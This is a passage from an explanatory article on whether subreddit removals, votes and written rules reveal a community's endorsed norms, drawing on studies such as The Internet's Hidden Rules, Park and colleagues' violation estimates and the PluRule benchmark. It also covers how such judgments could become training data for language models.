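# Moderation decisions and community rules as evidence of a community's endorsed norms

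## How online communities judge what is posted in them

An online community is a group of people who meet on a website to talk about a shared interest. Most communities judge what their members post by writing rules, removing some comments and leaving others up, and voting posts up or down. On a few platforms, users also rate the corrective notes they attach to one another's posts. Social scientists treat these judgments as evidence of a community's norms, or shared standards of behaviour. Some AI researchers now want to use the judgments as an alignment signal, which is data that indicates which of a model's outputs are better or worse. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), for example, proposes a way to fit a language model to what a community accepts.

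The alternative is to train on everything members post, with no record of how anyone received it. A removal, approval, rule, vote or rating is a second-order judgment, meaning a judgment about a post. How much can be learned from such a judgment depends on how it was made, and most of the research on that question concerns one site, Reddit.

### How a subreddit works

Reddit has over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Each community, called a subreddit, has a topic, a name that starts with "r/", and its own rules and moderators. The moderators, who are usually unpaid volunteers, write the rules and can remove or approve posts. The rules appear in a sidebar next to the discussion. Members post links, pictures or text and comment on each other's posts. Anyone with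 an account can vote a comment up or down, and the votes help determine how prominently it appears. Readers can report comments they think break the rules.

Programs do much of the first sorting. The best known is AutoModerator, which removes posts or holds them for review when they match words and patterns chosen by a subreddit's moderators. Held posts and those reported by members go to a shared list, the moderation queue, where a human moderator approves or removes each one. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about this queue. Most regularly left it to check the surrounding conversation or the author's history before deciding, so a careful removal may depend on context that can't be inferred from the comment's text.

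Members see little of how moderators judge comments. In r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, the words "Comment removed by moderator" replace the text of a removed comment. A moderator usually adds a reply explaining how to appeal (*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, 2019). The moderation log is a fuller record, listing every removal and approval with the account that made it. Some subreddits publish theirs. Decisions about individual comments far outnumber rule changes in one collection of public logs, from *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025). It contains 5,685 removals and 3,374 approvals of comments, and 67 entries in which a moderator created, edited or deleted a rule.

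In August 2026 Reddit began offering newly created subreddits a tool called Rules Hub, which uses a large language model to assess whether a post violates the intent of a rule, whereas the existing AutoModerator matches patterns. Moderators still write the rules. They choose whether a suspected violation goes to the moderation queue or is removed automatically, and they can test a rule on old posts first, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Reddit expects Rules Hub and its companion tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, though not yet in larger or more complicated communities.

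### What members do and what they endorse

People use "norm" both for what is usual and for what is right. The psychologist Robert Cialdini separated the two senses. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. For example, littering can be common in a park even if nearly all its visitors condemn it.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri frames the distinction in terms of people's beliefs. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises it, people follow a social norm because they hold both empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A person who prefers to conform only while both beliefs hold will drop the norm when either fails. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show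 that people are following a social norm. Almost everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, for example, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did or thought.

In an online community, a practised norm is a regularity in what members do, and an endorsed norm is a standard that members, when asked, say people in the community ought to follow. Bicchieri would add that members' own views about what people ought to do can differ from their guesses about everyone else's views. In one study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the same landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A moderator who removes something on the grounds that "people here hate this" is making the same kind of guess about other people's views.

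What people post in an online community can differ from what its moderators allow. On Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, users routinely post comments to say thank you, and moderators routinely delete them as a distraction from the exchange of knowledge, according to *Norm violation in online communities* (2020). A model would learn to say thanks from the comments as users wrote them, but would learn not to from the deletions.

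One comment can point to many different norms, as an invented example shows. In a science question forum, a member asks why coffee keeps some people awake longer than others. Somebody replies, "Ask me at 4 a.m., I'll be up." The joke gets 240 upvotes. One member reports it, and an hour later a moderator removes it. The sidebar rule reads "Answers must cite a published source", but four of the six serious answers in the thread cite nothing, and nobody reports or removes them.

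Someone who looked only at the posts and found many similar jokes would conclude that joking is normal in this forum. The votes suggest that readers welcome a good joke, although some of those readers may have come from elsewhere on the site and never seen the rules. The removal suggests that jokes do not belong there. The written rule is about sources, not humour, and taken literally it also prohibits the four unsourced answers. Each of these four pieces of evidence suggests a different norm, and nobody has yet asked the members what they think.

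### From a removal to an endorsed norm

Researchers who treat a removal as evidence of an endorsed norm are relying on a chain of assumptions, usually without spelling it out:

1. Somebody noticed the comment.
2. Whoever or whatever made the decision judged that particular comment.
3. The decision applied a norm, and was no slip or convenience.
4. Members would endorse that norm.

Each link can fail.

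Moderators see far from everything that is posted, so leaving a comment up does not show that they approve of it. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, used classifiers to pick out suspect comments in 97 of the most popular subreddits, then had paid annotators check a sample against eight norms that nearly all large subreddits enforce, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. Moderators had removed about one in twenty of the violating comments in 2016–17 and about one in ten in December 2020. Moderators left some of the rest up deliberately, because some subreddits allow vulgar or sexual comments, but the figures do not separate what they tolerated from what they missed.

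A comment can also enter the log without anybody having judged it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits over five years and found that bots took 44% of the actions. A word filter reflects a moderator's judgment of the word, made in advance and without seeing the comment. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the entire thread under review, in which case a polite comment is treated the same as the rude ones around it. The 24 subreddits are mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs, so the proportions may well differ in forums on less contentious subjects. Rules Hub will further weaken the link between log entries and human judgment, because a language model that removes a comment applies its own interpretation of a rule that a human wrote.

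Even when a human read the comment and made the decision, the reason for it is usually missing. Alipour and colleagues found an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments, about 16%. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), which infers norms from removals on a large scale, notes that the exact reason behind each removal is unknown. Haste may be one factor. A moderator in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey described clearing a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes. A full queue at that speed leaves about four seconds per item, which is enough to spot spam but not much time to recognize sarcasm.

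Moderators may also remove comments for their own convenience. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) looked at comments containing the word "mod" (short for moderator). In 34% of the subreddits in its dataset, more than 80% of these comments had been removed, though any oversampling of removed comments would inflate these rates. Many subreddits also openly enforce a norm against abusing moderators. Still, when moderators remove complaints about moderators, an outsider can't easily tell whether they are upholding the community's standards or avoiding complaints they don't want to deal with.

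Members can publicly reject a norm that their moderators endorse. On October 24, 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, a subreddit for software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, barred AI projects and added further posting rules. Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the new rules also shut out people who maintain a project alone and people who do not speak English. Popular AI (2026), a newsletter plainly hostile to the rules, reported in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* that the backlash had led to a promise within days to revisit them. The backlash shows that some members objected, but not how many silently agreed. Finding that out would require asking members, as researchers had already done in r/ChangeMyView.

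### Why use these judgments at all

Raw posts have a worse problem as evidence than these weak links, because people often post things they would not defend as a standard for anyone. Park and colleagues point to research showing that a bad mood and a hostile thread can tip ordinary users into flaming, or unplanned outbursts of abuse. Someone who calls a stranger an idiot may not believe that people ought to call strangers idiots. This gap between belief and behaviour also appears offline. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reports that psychologists have repeatedly looked for a match between people's personal beliefs about right conduct and what they do, and that many studies fail to find one. Even beliefs about honesty, which people usually acquire in childhood, tend to be uncorrelated with behaviour.

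Someone who removes, approves or reports a comment makes a second-order judgment, because they have to take some view of whether the comment belongs. That view may be hurried or self-serving, but it is about what people ought to post, which a raw post need not express any view on.

The first doubt is whether the community holds the norms behind moderation decisions, or only its moderators do. Of the 386 subreddits for which Bajpai and Chandrasekharan could retrieve public data, 42% had over 100,000 subscribers, while 59% had between two and ten moderators, some of them possibly inactive. The five years of logs studied by Alipour and colleagues record the actions of just 783 human moderators. Even if a removal is an excellent guide to what those few people endorse, it could be a poor guide to what a hundred thousand subscribers endorse. Votes draw on many more people, but we don't know who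 they are or what they meant by their votes. Community Notes, the system on the platform X through which users rate corrective notes, counts agreement across opposing camps instead of adding up votes.

### How judgments become training data, and how researchers score the result

The simplest way to teach a language model a community's habits is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model to imitate a set of texts by making each next word in them more probable. The choice of texts can reflect second-order judgments. For instance, the trainer might keep only comments that moderators approved, so that the fine-tuning includes no examples of bad comments.

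A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. In the science forum, the prompt is the question about coffee, and the responses are the joke and a properly sourced answer. Suppose the joke got 240 upvotes and the answer got 15. A trainer who goes by votes marks the joke as better, while a trainer who goes by the removal of the joke marks the answer as better. The two choices would train a model toward opposite preferences, and the mathematics used in training would not detect a wrong label.

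A reward model is a second model that learns from many such pairs to give any response a score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly.

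Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without the separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model as it was before training, and defines the score of a response by how much more probable that response has become since:

score = β × log(probability now / probability in the frozen copy)

The number β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Training puts these scores into the same formula as before and raises the better response's score relative to the worse one's. DPO is simpler to run, but like a reward model, it assumes the labels in the pairs are correct, so the model also learns from a comment labeled "better" only because no moderator saw it.

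Correlation is one of two measures that studies of these signals use repeatedly. It describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise exactly together). It does not reflect a constant difference. If one moderator scores every comment two points more harshly than another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

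AUROC measures how well a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, tells two groups apart. For comment removal, it is the chance that the classifier ranks a random removed comment above a random one that stayed up. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When removals are rare, a classifier with a high AUROC can still flag many comments that moderators left up. If moderators removed 50 of 1,000 comments, a classifier with an AUROC of around 0.9 might flag 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 that stayed up. About two thirds of its flags would then be on comments that moderators had left up.

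## Norms inferred from millions of removed comments on Reddit

Once a moderator removes a comment from Reddit, outsiders can no longer read it. To study removed comments, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, copied comments from Reddit's public feed as people posted them, from May 2016 to March 2017. Their program requested each comment again 24 hours later. In place of the text, Reddit returned "removed" if a moderator or Reddit administrator had removed the comment, and "deleted" if the author had withdrawn it. The researchers matched the removed comments to the saved copies and recovered 4.6 million of them.

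The researchers then excluded about 100,000 AutoModerator notices and more than a million replies to other removed comments. Moderators often remove such replies along with the parent comment, whatever they contain. The researchers also dropped non-English subreddits and any with fewer than 5,000 removals. That left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits, which ranged from r/funny, with 19 million subscribers, to r/PurplePillDebate, with 16,000. The data did not show why any comment was removed, or whether a person or AutoModerator removed it.

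### One classifier for each subreddit

Chandrasekharan and colleagues wanted to group subreddits by what their moderators object to. Grouping removed comments by vocabulary would mostly group them by subject, since most comments removed from r/nba, for example, are about basketball. So the researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. Each classifier uses the words and short phrases in a comment to predict whether that subreddit's moderators would remove it.

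The researchers then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through all 100 classifiers. Each classifier predicted whether its subreddit's moderators would have removed a comment if someone had posted it there. A comment removed from r/nba thus got a prediction for r/science, although no r/science moderator ever saw it.

To find macro norms, which moderators enforce across most of Reddit, the researchers took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. For narrower norms they first grouped subreddits whose classifiers gave similar predictions. This produced ten clusters. Six contained between 3 and 43 subreddits, and these yielded the meso norms, shared by a group of subreddits. The other four each contained a single subreddit and yielded the micro norms. Within each cluster the researchers ranked comments by a ratio:

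share of classifiers inside the cluster that would remove the comment ÷ share of classifiers outside it that would

If 15 of the 18 subreddits in a cluster would remove a comment, but only 8 of the 82 others would, the ratio of the two shares is about 8.5. The researchers kept the top 1% of comments for each cluster.

A topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, divided each collection of removed comments into ten topics. Three annotators read ten typical comments from each topic, separately wrote down which norm the comments seemed to break, and then met to resolve disagreements. They could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. From the other 68, they identified 8 macro norms, 21 meso norms and 15 micro norms.

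### Macro, meso and micro norms

The eight macro norms prohibit:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- telling someone that they are too sensitive
- links to pornography
- verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- abuse or criticism of moderators
- opposing political views about Donald Trump

The meso and micro norms are more varied, as a selection shows.

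| Level | What moderators appear to remove | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Meso | Stock meme replies, such as "mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" | 18 subreddits, including r/worldnews and r/explainlikeimfive |
| Meso | Attempts at jokes or sarcasm | 22 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians |
| Meso | Links to illegal live streams | 6 subreddits, mostly about games |
| Meso | Mockery of religion or nationality | r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool |
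| Micro | Theories remembered from high-school science | r/askscience |
| Micro | Guesses about other people's motives | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
| Micro | Arguing with or undermining the author of a post | r/creepyPMs, a support forum |

Most of the norms on the full list do not appear in any subreddit's written rules, according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues.

Calling the norm about Trump universal is odd, because moderators in different subreddits remove different views. The 100 subreddits included both r/The_Donald and r/EnoughTrumpSpam, whose moderators presumably removed comments from opposite sides. A model trained on removals from both might learn to avoid discussing Trump at all, even though neither community wanted that.

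Some of the meso norms may be by-products of the method. The largest cluster includes r/nba, r/The_Donald, r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, and one of the norms they supposedly share is a ban on excessive hedging. The example is a mild remark that someone may not have meant what another reader thought they meant. The moderators of 43 such different subreddits are unlikely to all object to "maybe" and "not necessarily". More likely, people hedge in long arguments, which moderators remove for other reasons.

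The classifiers are also fairly weak. Their average F1 score was 71.4%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that moderators had really removed, with recall, the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the test comments had been removed, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67% for the removed class. Agreement among 96 weak classifiers is still decent evidence, since their individual errors should partly cancel out. This makes the macro norms the best-supported part of the study. Each micro norm depends on a single classifier disagreeing with the other 99, so its errors can't cancel out in the same way.

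The 2019 follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, found the same eight norms with a lower threshold, requiring agreement from only 85 of the 100 classifiers. It also released more than 40,000 removed comments labelled by the norm they broke. A program assigned these labels by taking the 5,000 or so comments whose vocabulary best fitted each topic. A comment labelled as a personal attack therefore resembles other personal attacks, but a moderator may have removed it for another reason. The paper also attributes all the removals to human moderators, although according to the 2018 study these could not be separated from AutoModerator's.

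### Norms that a toxicity filter would miss

Several of the macro norms are ones you would expect any large website to enforce, and a trainer could cover those with an off-the-shelf filter for toxic language instead of removal data. But the 2018 study also found that moderators in r/AskReddit, r/askscience and two of the larger clusters removed comments that only say thank you. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that thanks matter to the two people talking but are clutter for everyone else.

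Stack Overflow, the programming site, openly states a version of this norm. *Norm violation in online communities* tracked the comments posted there under the Java and Python tags on December 2, 2019. By mid-February, 3,221 of them had disappeared. Thanks, which no toxicity filter would have flagged, made up 12% of these, and apologies and welcomes to new members made up 2% each. Nearly all the rest were comments the researchers classed as no longer needed, such as "That would be a nice idea," and only nine were harassment.

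The 12% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data do not distinguish comments that moderators deleted from those removed by the people who posted them, some of whom may have deleted their own thanks. The norm is credible because Stack Overflow's users have discussed it in public, under the heading "No Thanks, Damn It!"

On Reddit, too, most removals have little to do with offensive language. For *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French over three weeks. Moderators had removed just under 2% of them. The researchers labelled 1,238 comments by hand and judged 28% of the removed ones offensive, against 20% of those still up. Classifiers trained to detect offensive language detected it well in Reddit comments but were close to useless at predicting removals.

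One of the inoffensive comments removed was in r/halo, a subreddit about a video game. The commenter was disappointed with a Halo-branded console, and Ye and colleagues guess that moderators removed the comment for criticising a product the subreddit supports. If they are right, the removal reveals a norm, but the members who bought the console might not endorse that norm.

### Scoring single expressions

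The 2018 study described norms in broad terms such as "personal attacks", without showing which words or subjects led to removal in a given subreddit. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tried to find out, using the same removals from 2016–17. It trained one model per subreddit, in an unusual way. For each training comment, the program cut out a random stretch of words and gave the model the stretch and the remainder separately. The model scored each part, and the sum of the scores determined the prediction:

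P(removed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of stretch + score of remainder))

Because the stretch of text could be very short, the model had to learn meaningful scores for a few words on their own. After training, the researchers could give it a single expression and get a probability of removal. They did this for tens of thousands of expressions, one to nine words long, which let them compare subreddits phrase by phrase.

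The short phrases contain much of the information. When the model was given a comment only three words at a time, its average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier that was given the whole comment. When ChatGPT was given only the subreddit's name, its AUROC was 0.72, and adding the written rules did not help.

Some scores point to criteria that an outsider would struggle to infer from any rule. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, against an average of 0.56 across subreddits, because members there used it to accuse one another of being Russian spies. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies scored high. The researchers read the comments behind those scores and found that moderators had often removed them for criticising game companies. "Utah" and "San Francisco" also scored high there, apparently because r/Games is unusually strict about staying on topic.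 In r/fantasyfootball, high-scoring phrases included "thinking about starting" and "should I use". These do trace back to a written rule against separate threads about a member's own team, but the data did not show whether the comments came from such threads.

These scores are easy to misread. Half the comments in the training data were removed ones, while the paper puts the usual share on Reddit at about 5%. The scores can be adjusted for this:

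odds of removal on Reddit = odds in the training data × (share removed / share kept)

A score of 0.96 means the odds of removal are 24 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by 5/95, the odds of removal when 5% of comments are removed, gives about 1.3 to 1, or a 56% chance of removal. The same correction turns the average score for "Trump", 0.79, into a chance of about 17%. If the 80% removal rate for comments containing "mod" comes from the same balanced data, as it appears to, it would also fall to about 17%.

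A high score can also reflect the context in which a word usually appears. The researchers had AI models write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without criticising anyone, and 16 of 60 subreddit classifiers flagged all 50. Those moderators may dislike any mention of themselves, but it seems at least as likely that people in 2016 mostly mentioned moderators to insult them, and that the classifiers learned the word instead of the insult. The paper warns that such models may pick up spurious patterns rather than what moderators intend. The sampling may be another source of error, since the comments that stayed up came only from October and November 2016, while the removed ones covered ten months. A word that was popular in the other eight months could look like a cause of removal.

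The method is therefore more useful for suggesting norms than for establishing them. The r/Games pattern is worth pursuing because the researchers went back and read the comments.

### Does leaving a comment up mean approving it?

All of these classifiers used comments that had stayed up as examples of what moderators accept. Chandrasekharan and colleagues knew that moderators had not seen all of these comments, but did not measure how many violations remained among them.

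Park and colleagues estimated how often comments that stay up violate the macro norms. They used 97 of the same 100 subreddits, since three no longer existed, and trained new classifiers on the 2016–17 removals. They then drew 5,000 comments that had stayed up in each subreddit and marked a comment as suspect if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it. Paid annotators who had passed a training test checked 32 suspect comments per subreddit against the eight macro norms, with three annotators reading each comment. About one in five of these comments violated a norm. One of the researchers also read 1,000 comments to see what the classifiers had missed, and found violations in about 1% of those below the threshold.

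The estimate combines the violation rates among flagged and unflagged comments. In r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of the comments that had stayed up. If 20% of the flagged comments and 1% of the rest were violations, the overall violation rate would be 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01, or just under 6%. Park and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data to see how much the estimate could vary by chance.

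| | May 2016–March 2017 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among comments left up | 6.25% | 4.28% |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.36–7.13% | 2.50–6.26% |
| Share of all violations that moderators removed | 4.86% | 10.54% |

Both changes are improvements, but the later sample covers only three weeks, with eight annotated comments per subreddit. Park and colleagues also note that troublemakers may have moved to newer subreddits. Among the violations left up, the share of inflammatory political comments fell from 30% to 14%, while the share of personal attacks rose from 49% to 62%.

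Some subreddits permit comments that break a macro norm, so Park and colleagues recalculated the 2016–17 rate without the 17 political and adult subreddits, and it was still 5.26%. They also argue that the true rate could be higher in many communities, because they did not count breaches of local norms or comments that were offensive only in context.

*Crossmod* (2019) reports a smaller experiment with a tool that flags comments by pooling classifiers trained on many subreddits' removals. Four moderators reviewed comments from two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers each. They said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments the tool had flagged, yet 98.3% of these were still online. The panel was tiny, and it is easier to condemn a comment in a study than to remove it and deal with the angry author. Still, if moderators had been leaving such comments up on purpose, the panel should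 have wanted to keep far more of them.

How much we can infer from a comment being left up also depends on the subreddit. Park and colleagues estimated that violations made up 0.9% of the comments left up in r/AskHistorians and 14.5% in r/politics. Subreddits with more moderators per comment had fewer violations. A comment left up in r/AskHistorians probably met the moderators' standards, or at least did not obviously break them, while one in r/politics may have stayed up only because the moderators had too many comments to review.

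Moderators missed some kinds of violation more than others. In 2016–17 they removed about 35% of pornographic links and 26% of comments abusing or criticising moderators, but only about 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. The rate for links may be higher because filters catch them easily. Moderators may also be more likely to notice comments about themselves, or to mind them more. Removal rates are therefore an unreliable measure of how much a community cares about each norm.

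Violating comments that stayed up in 2016–17 had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 7.3, which is lower than the overall average of 10.3 but clearly positive. A trainer who kept only comments that were both left up and upvoted would still have kept many of the violating ones.

### What missed violations do to training data

A trainer who wants a model to imitate acceptable comments might fine-tune it on comments that moderators left up. By Park and colleagues' figures, this data would contain almost as many violations of the eight macro norms as the unfiltered comments. About 253 million comments stayed up in the 97 subreddits in 2016–17, and 6.25% of them, or 15.8 million, broke a macro norm. If moderators removed 4.86% of all violations, they removed about 800,000. Restoring every removed comment would raise the share of violations from 6.25% to about 6.5%.

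Filtering may help more with local norms. The 800,000 violations are less than a third of the 2.8 million removals, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that only 28% of removed comments were offensive. The rest presumably include jokes in r/science, thank-yous in r/AskReddit, and many accidents. Removal rates in Ye and colleagues' data ranged from zero to almost 22% across subreddits. Where moderators remove a fifth of comments, leaving those comments out could substantially change what a model learns.

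Removals do little to clean up a set of texts for imitation, but they are more useful for comparison. By the same arithmetic, around 30% of removed comments broke a macro norm, against 6.25% of those left up. This difference let the classifiers detect the macro norms even though moderators left up some 95% of violations. If a trainer paired removed comments at random with ones left up and marked the latter as better, the label would be right about six times in seven among pairs in which exactly one comment broke a macro norm. Such pairs can therefore teach a model that comments with insults are worse than comments without them, despite a fair number of wrong labels.

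## Written rules and the attempt to predict removals from them

Removals rarely come with a reason, so anyone who infers norms from them has to guess what the moderators objected to. Written rules seem to avoid this problem, since a trainer could give them to a model directly. How well that would work depends on where the rules came from and how much of the moderators' behavior follows from them.

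### What the rules contain

Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, drew up the first taxonomy of subreddit rules. They picked 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 of the most popular and found written rules in 523 of them, about seven each. They sorted the 3,789 rules into 24 overlapping types, such as harassment, spam, spoilers and formatting. Some rules were hard to classify, such as "Your post must contain otters" in r/otterable, which fits only under staying on topic.

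A subreddit's subject predicted its rules better than its size did. Among subreddits with rules, 56% of art subreddits had a rule about copyright, compared with about 10% overall.

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities, which account for about two thirds of all activity on Reddit. They took the rules from copies of subreddit front pages that the Internet Archive saved between April 2018 and December 2023, and classified them using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

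| Subject of the rule | Share of communities with at least one |
|---|---|
| Content of posts | 90% |
| Spam, low-quality or off-topic posts | 75% |
| Respect for others | 72% |
| Format of posts | 44% |
| Advertising and trade | 43% |
| Who may take part | 21% |
| Divisive subjects, such as politics | 20% |

Many of the rules are very broad. Two examples from the researchers' codebook are "Don't be an ass" and "Low effort & low quality content." A newcomer couldn't tell from either rule exactly what the moderators would remove.

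Leibmann and colleagues also looked for signs of what members thought of how moderators ran their communities. A language model identified 3.8 million posts and comments about a community's own governance and classified each as positive, neutral or negative. In the average community, 11% were positive and 32% negative. They then compared communities with and without each type of rule, weighting them so that both groups had a similar mix of topics and sizes.

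Communities with rules about who may take part had 1.83 percentage points more positive comments than those without. Rules about formatting, tagging and advertising were also associated with more favourable comments, as were rules phrased as things to do instead of things to avoid. Many of these are housekeeping rules, which give people little to argue about. Rules about the content of posts were associated with both more praise and more criticism. Communities with careful tagging rules may also just have more attentive moderators, which weighting by topic and size would not correct for.

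Adding a rule made comments about governance slightly more favourable, but the effect was gone after roughly six months. Across 6,645 rule additions, the positive share of these comments rose by 0.61 percentage points compared with the year before, and the negative share fell by 0.77. Leibmann and colleagues suspect that members were partly responding to the sign that moderators were paying attention. That would explain the fading, although people may also stop remarking on a rule once they are used to it. Either way, talk about moderators is a poor measure of support for any particular rule.

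### Does a copied rule express a local norm?

A rule is better evidence of a community's own norm if somebody in that community thought about it. Word-for-word copying is rare on Reddit, where only 3% of the rules that Fiesler and colleagues coded by hand appeared verbatim in more than one subreddit in their sample. But interviews suggest that moderators often borrow rules and reword them.

In *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 people who run online communities. Nine came from subreddits, 14 from fan-written wikis on Fandom, and 17 from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. Most had looked for templates for their rules in other communities and copied or adapted them. The researchers had recruited from groups of communities with similar rules, so copying may be less common elsewhere.

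Copying went furthest in the Fediverse, where some leaders took another server's entire list of rules and never changed it. They often copied mastodon.social, one of the oldest and largest servers. Administrators can cut off servers they consider badly run, and these leaders wanted their rules to reassure other administrators. Rules adopted for that reason are weak evidence of what members want.

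The subreddit moderators did not describe copying for that purpose. Some used rules to set their community apart from its neighbours. One helps run both r/explainlikeimfive, where strict rules keep the explanations rigorous, and r/nostupidquestions, where looser rules keep the conversation open. Another said their team sometimes rewrites the rules to match how moderators have been applying them. These rewritten rules record norms that enforcement had already established.

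A few moderators asked their members about rules. The team at r/cybersecurity surveyed members about company blogs that advertise a service, and decided to allow them with a label. A subreddit for trading plants polls its members on disputed rules. Many of these polls split about evenly, and the moderators then wait a month and ask again. Until then, the existing rule stays in force even though about half of the voters want to change it.

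Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, traced how types of rule spread across 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. For each month they took pairs of subreddits in which one already had a certain type of rule, and modelled whether the other would adopt it. Larger subreddits were more likely to adopt rules of every type, whatever related subreddits did. Subreddits also tended to adopt the rules of others on similar topics. Sharing moderators helped spread some types, such as rules about staying on topic, but not rules about harassment or advertising. There was little sign that subreddits imitated the biggest ones.

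This study measures adoption, which can happen without copying. Two football forums might add the same rule in the same year because the same spammers targeted both. The categories are also rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model that assigned them, agreed with the majority of human coders on only 67% of a test sample. The researchers acknowledge that two subreddits with the same type of rule may enforce quite different norms.

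Van Koevering and colleagues found that subreddits were less likely to adopt several types of rules, including those about spam and harassment, if they shared many members with subreddits that already had such rules. Shared members did not make adoption significantly more likely for any type. If rules simply expressed what members want, subreddits with many members in common should come to have similar rules. The data are consistent with people wanting different things in different places, as the two question forums suggest, but also with rules following the moderators rather than the members.

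A rule's origin doesn't settle whether it expresses a local norm. "Be civil" may have everyone's support even if it came from another subreddit, and a rule that moderators wrote may reflect only their own taste. Researchers can learn more from whether moderators enforce a rule and whether members support it when asked.

### Rules that change behaviour

Rules can also shape the norms they are supposed to record. J. Nathan Matias tested this in r/science, which had about 13 million subscribers (*Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions*, 2019). Randomly chosen discussions displayed an announcement of the community's rules. Newcomers in those discussions were more than 8 percentage points more likely to comply with the rules than newcomers in the others, and their rate of participation was 70% higher on average.

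The announcement was randomly assigned to discussions, so it can safely be credited with the difference. How it worked is less clear. Matias attributes the improvement partly to how people behaved in the discussion and partly to who chose to join. Some newcomers may have behaved better than they otherwise would have, and some well-behaved newcomers may have joined who would have stayed away from a thread that looked unruly.

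In either case the announcement moved the practised norm towards the written one. This doesn't show that newcomers endorsed the rules, since they may have complied only to avoid a removal. But the experiment does make raw posts harder to separate from second-order judgments. Where a community displays its rules prominently, people write their posts with the rules in view, so the posts already reflect some of the moderators' standards.

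### PluRule: picking the rule that a comment broke

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on the link between rules and enforcement. A model receives a comment, the conversation around it and the subreddit's rules, and must pick the rule that the comment broke or answer "No rules broken". The benchmark contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 subreddits.

To build it, the researchers worked backwards from moderators' public explanations:

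1. They searched an archive of about 15 billion Reddit comments for official replies by moderators to other people's comments. They left out accounts that looked like bots, adult subreddits, and subreddits with fewer than two rules. About 9 million moderator comments remained.
2. They downloaded each subreddit's rules as of November 2025. An embedding model turned every moderator comment and every rule into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A comment matched a rule if their similarity was above 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. If two or more rules scored above 0.75, the researchers discarded the comment as ambiguous. This left 672,493 matches.
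3. They looked up the comment that each moderator had replied to, and paired it with a "compliant" comment under the same post that had drawn no reply from a moderator. They chose the one that shared the most of the preceding conversation. Most candidates dropped out because a comment or its author had disappeared, which left 16,289 pairs.
4. A language model checked whether the moderator was really announcing a violation of the matched rule or only discussing it. 13,371 pairs passed.

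Three of the researchers then read 100 of the moderators' explanations and picked the rule that each one cited. The automatic labels matched the researchers' choices in 96 cases.

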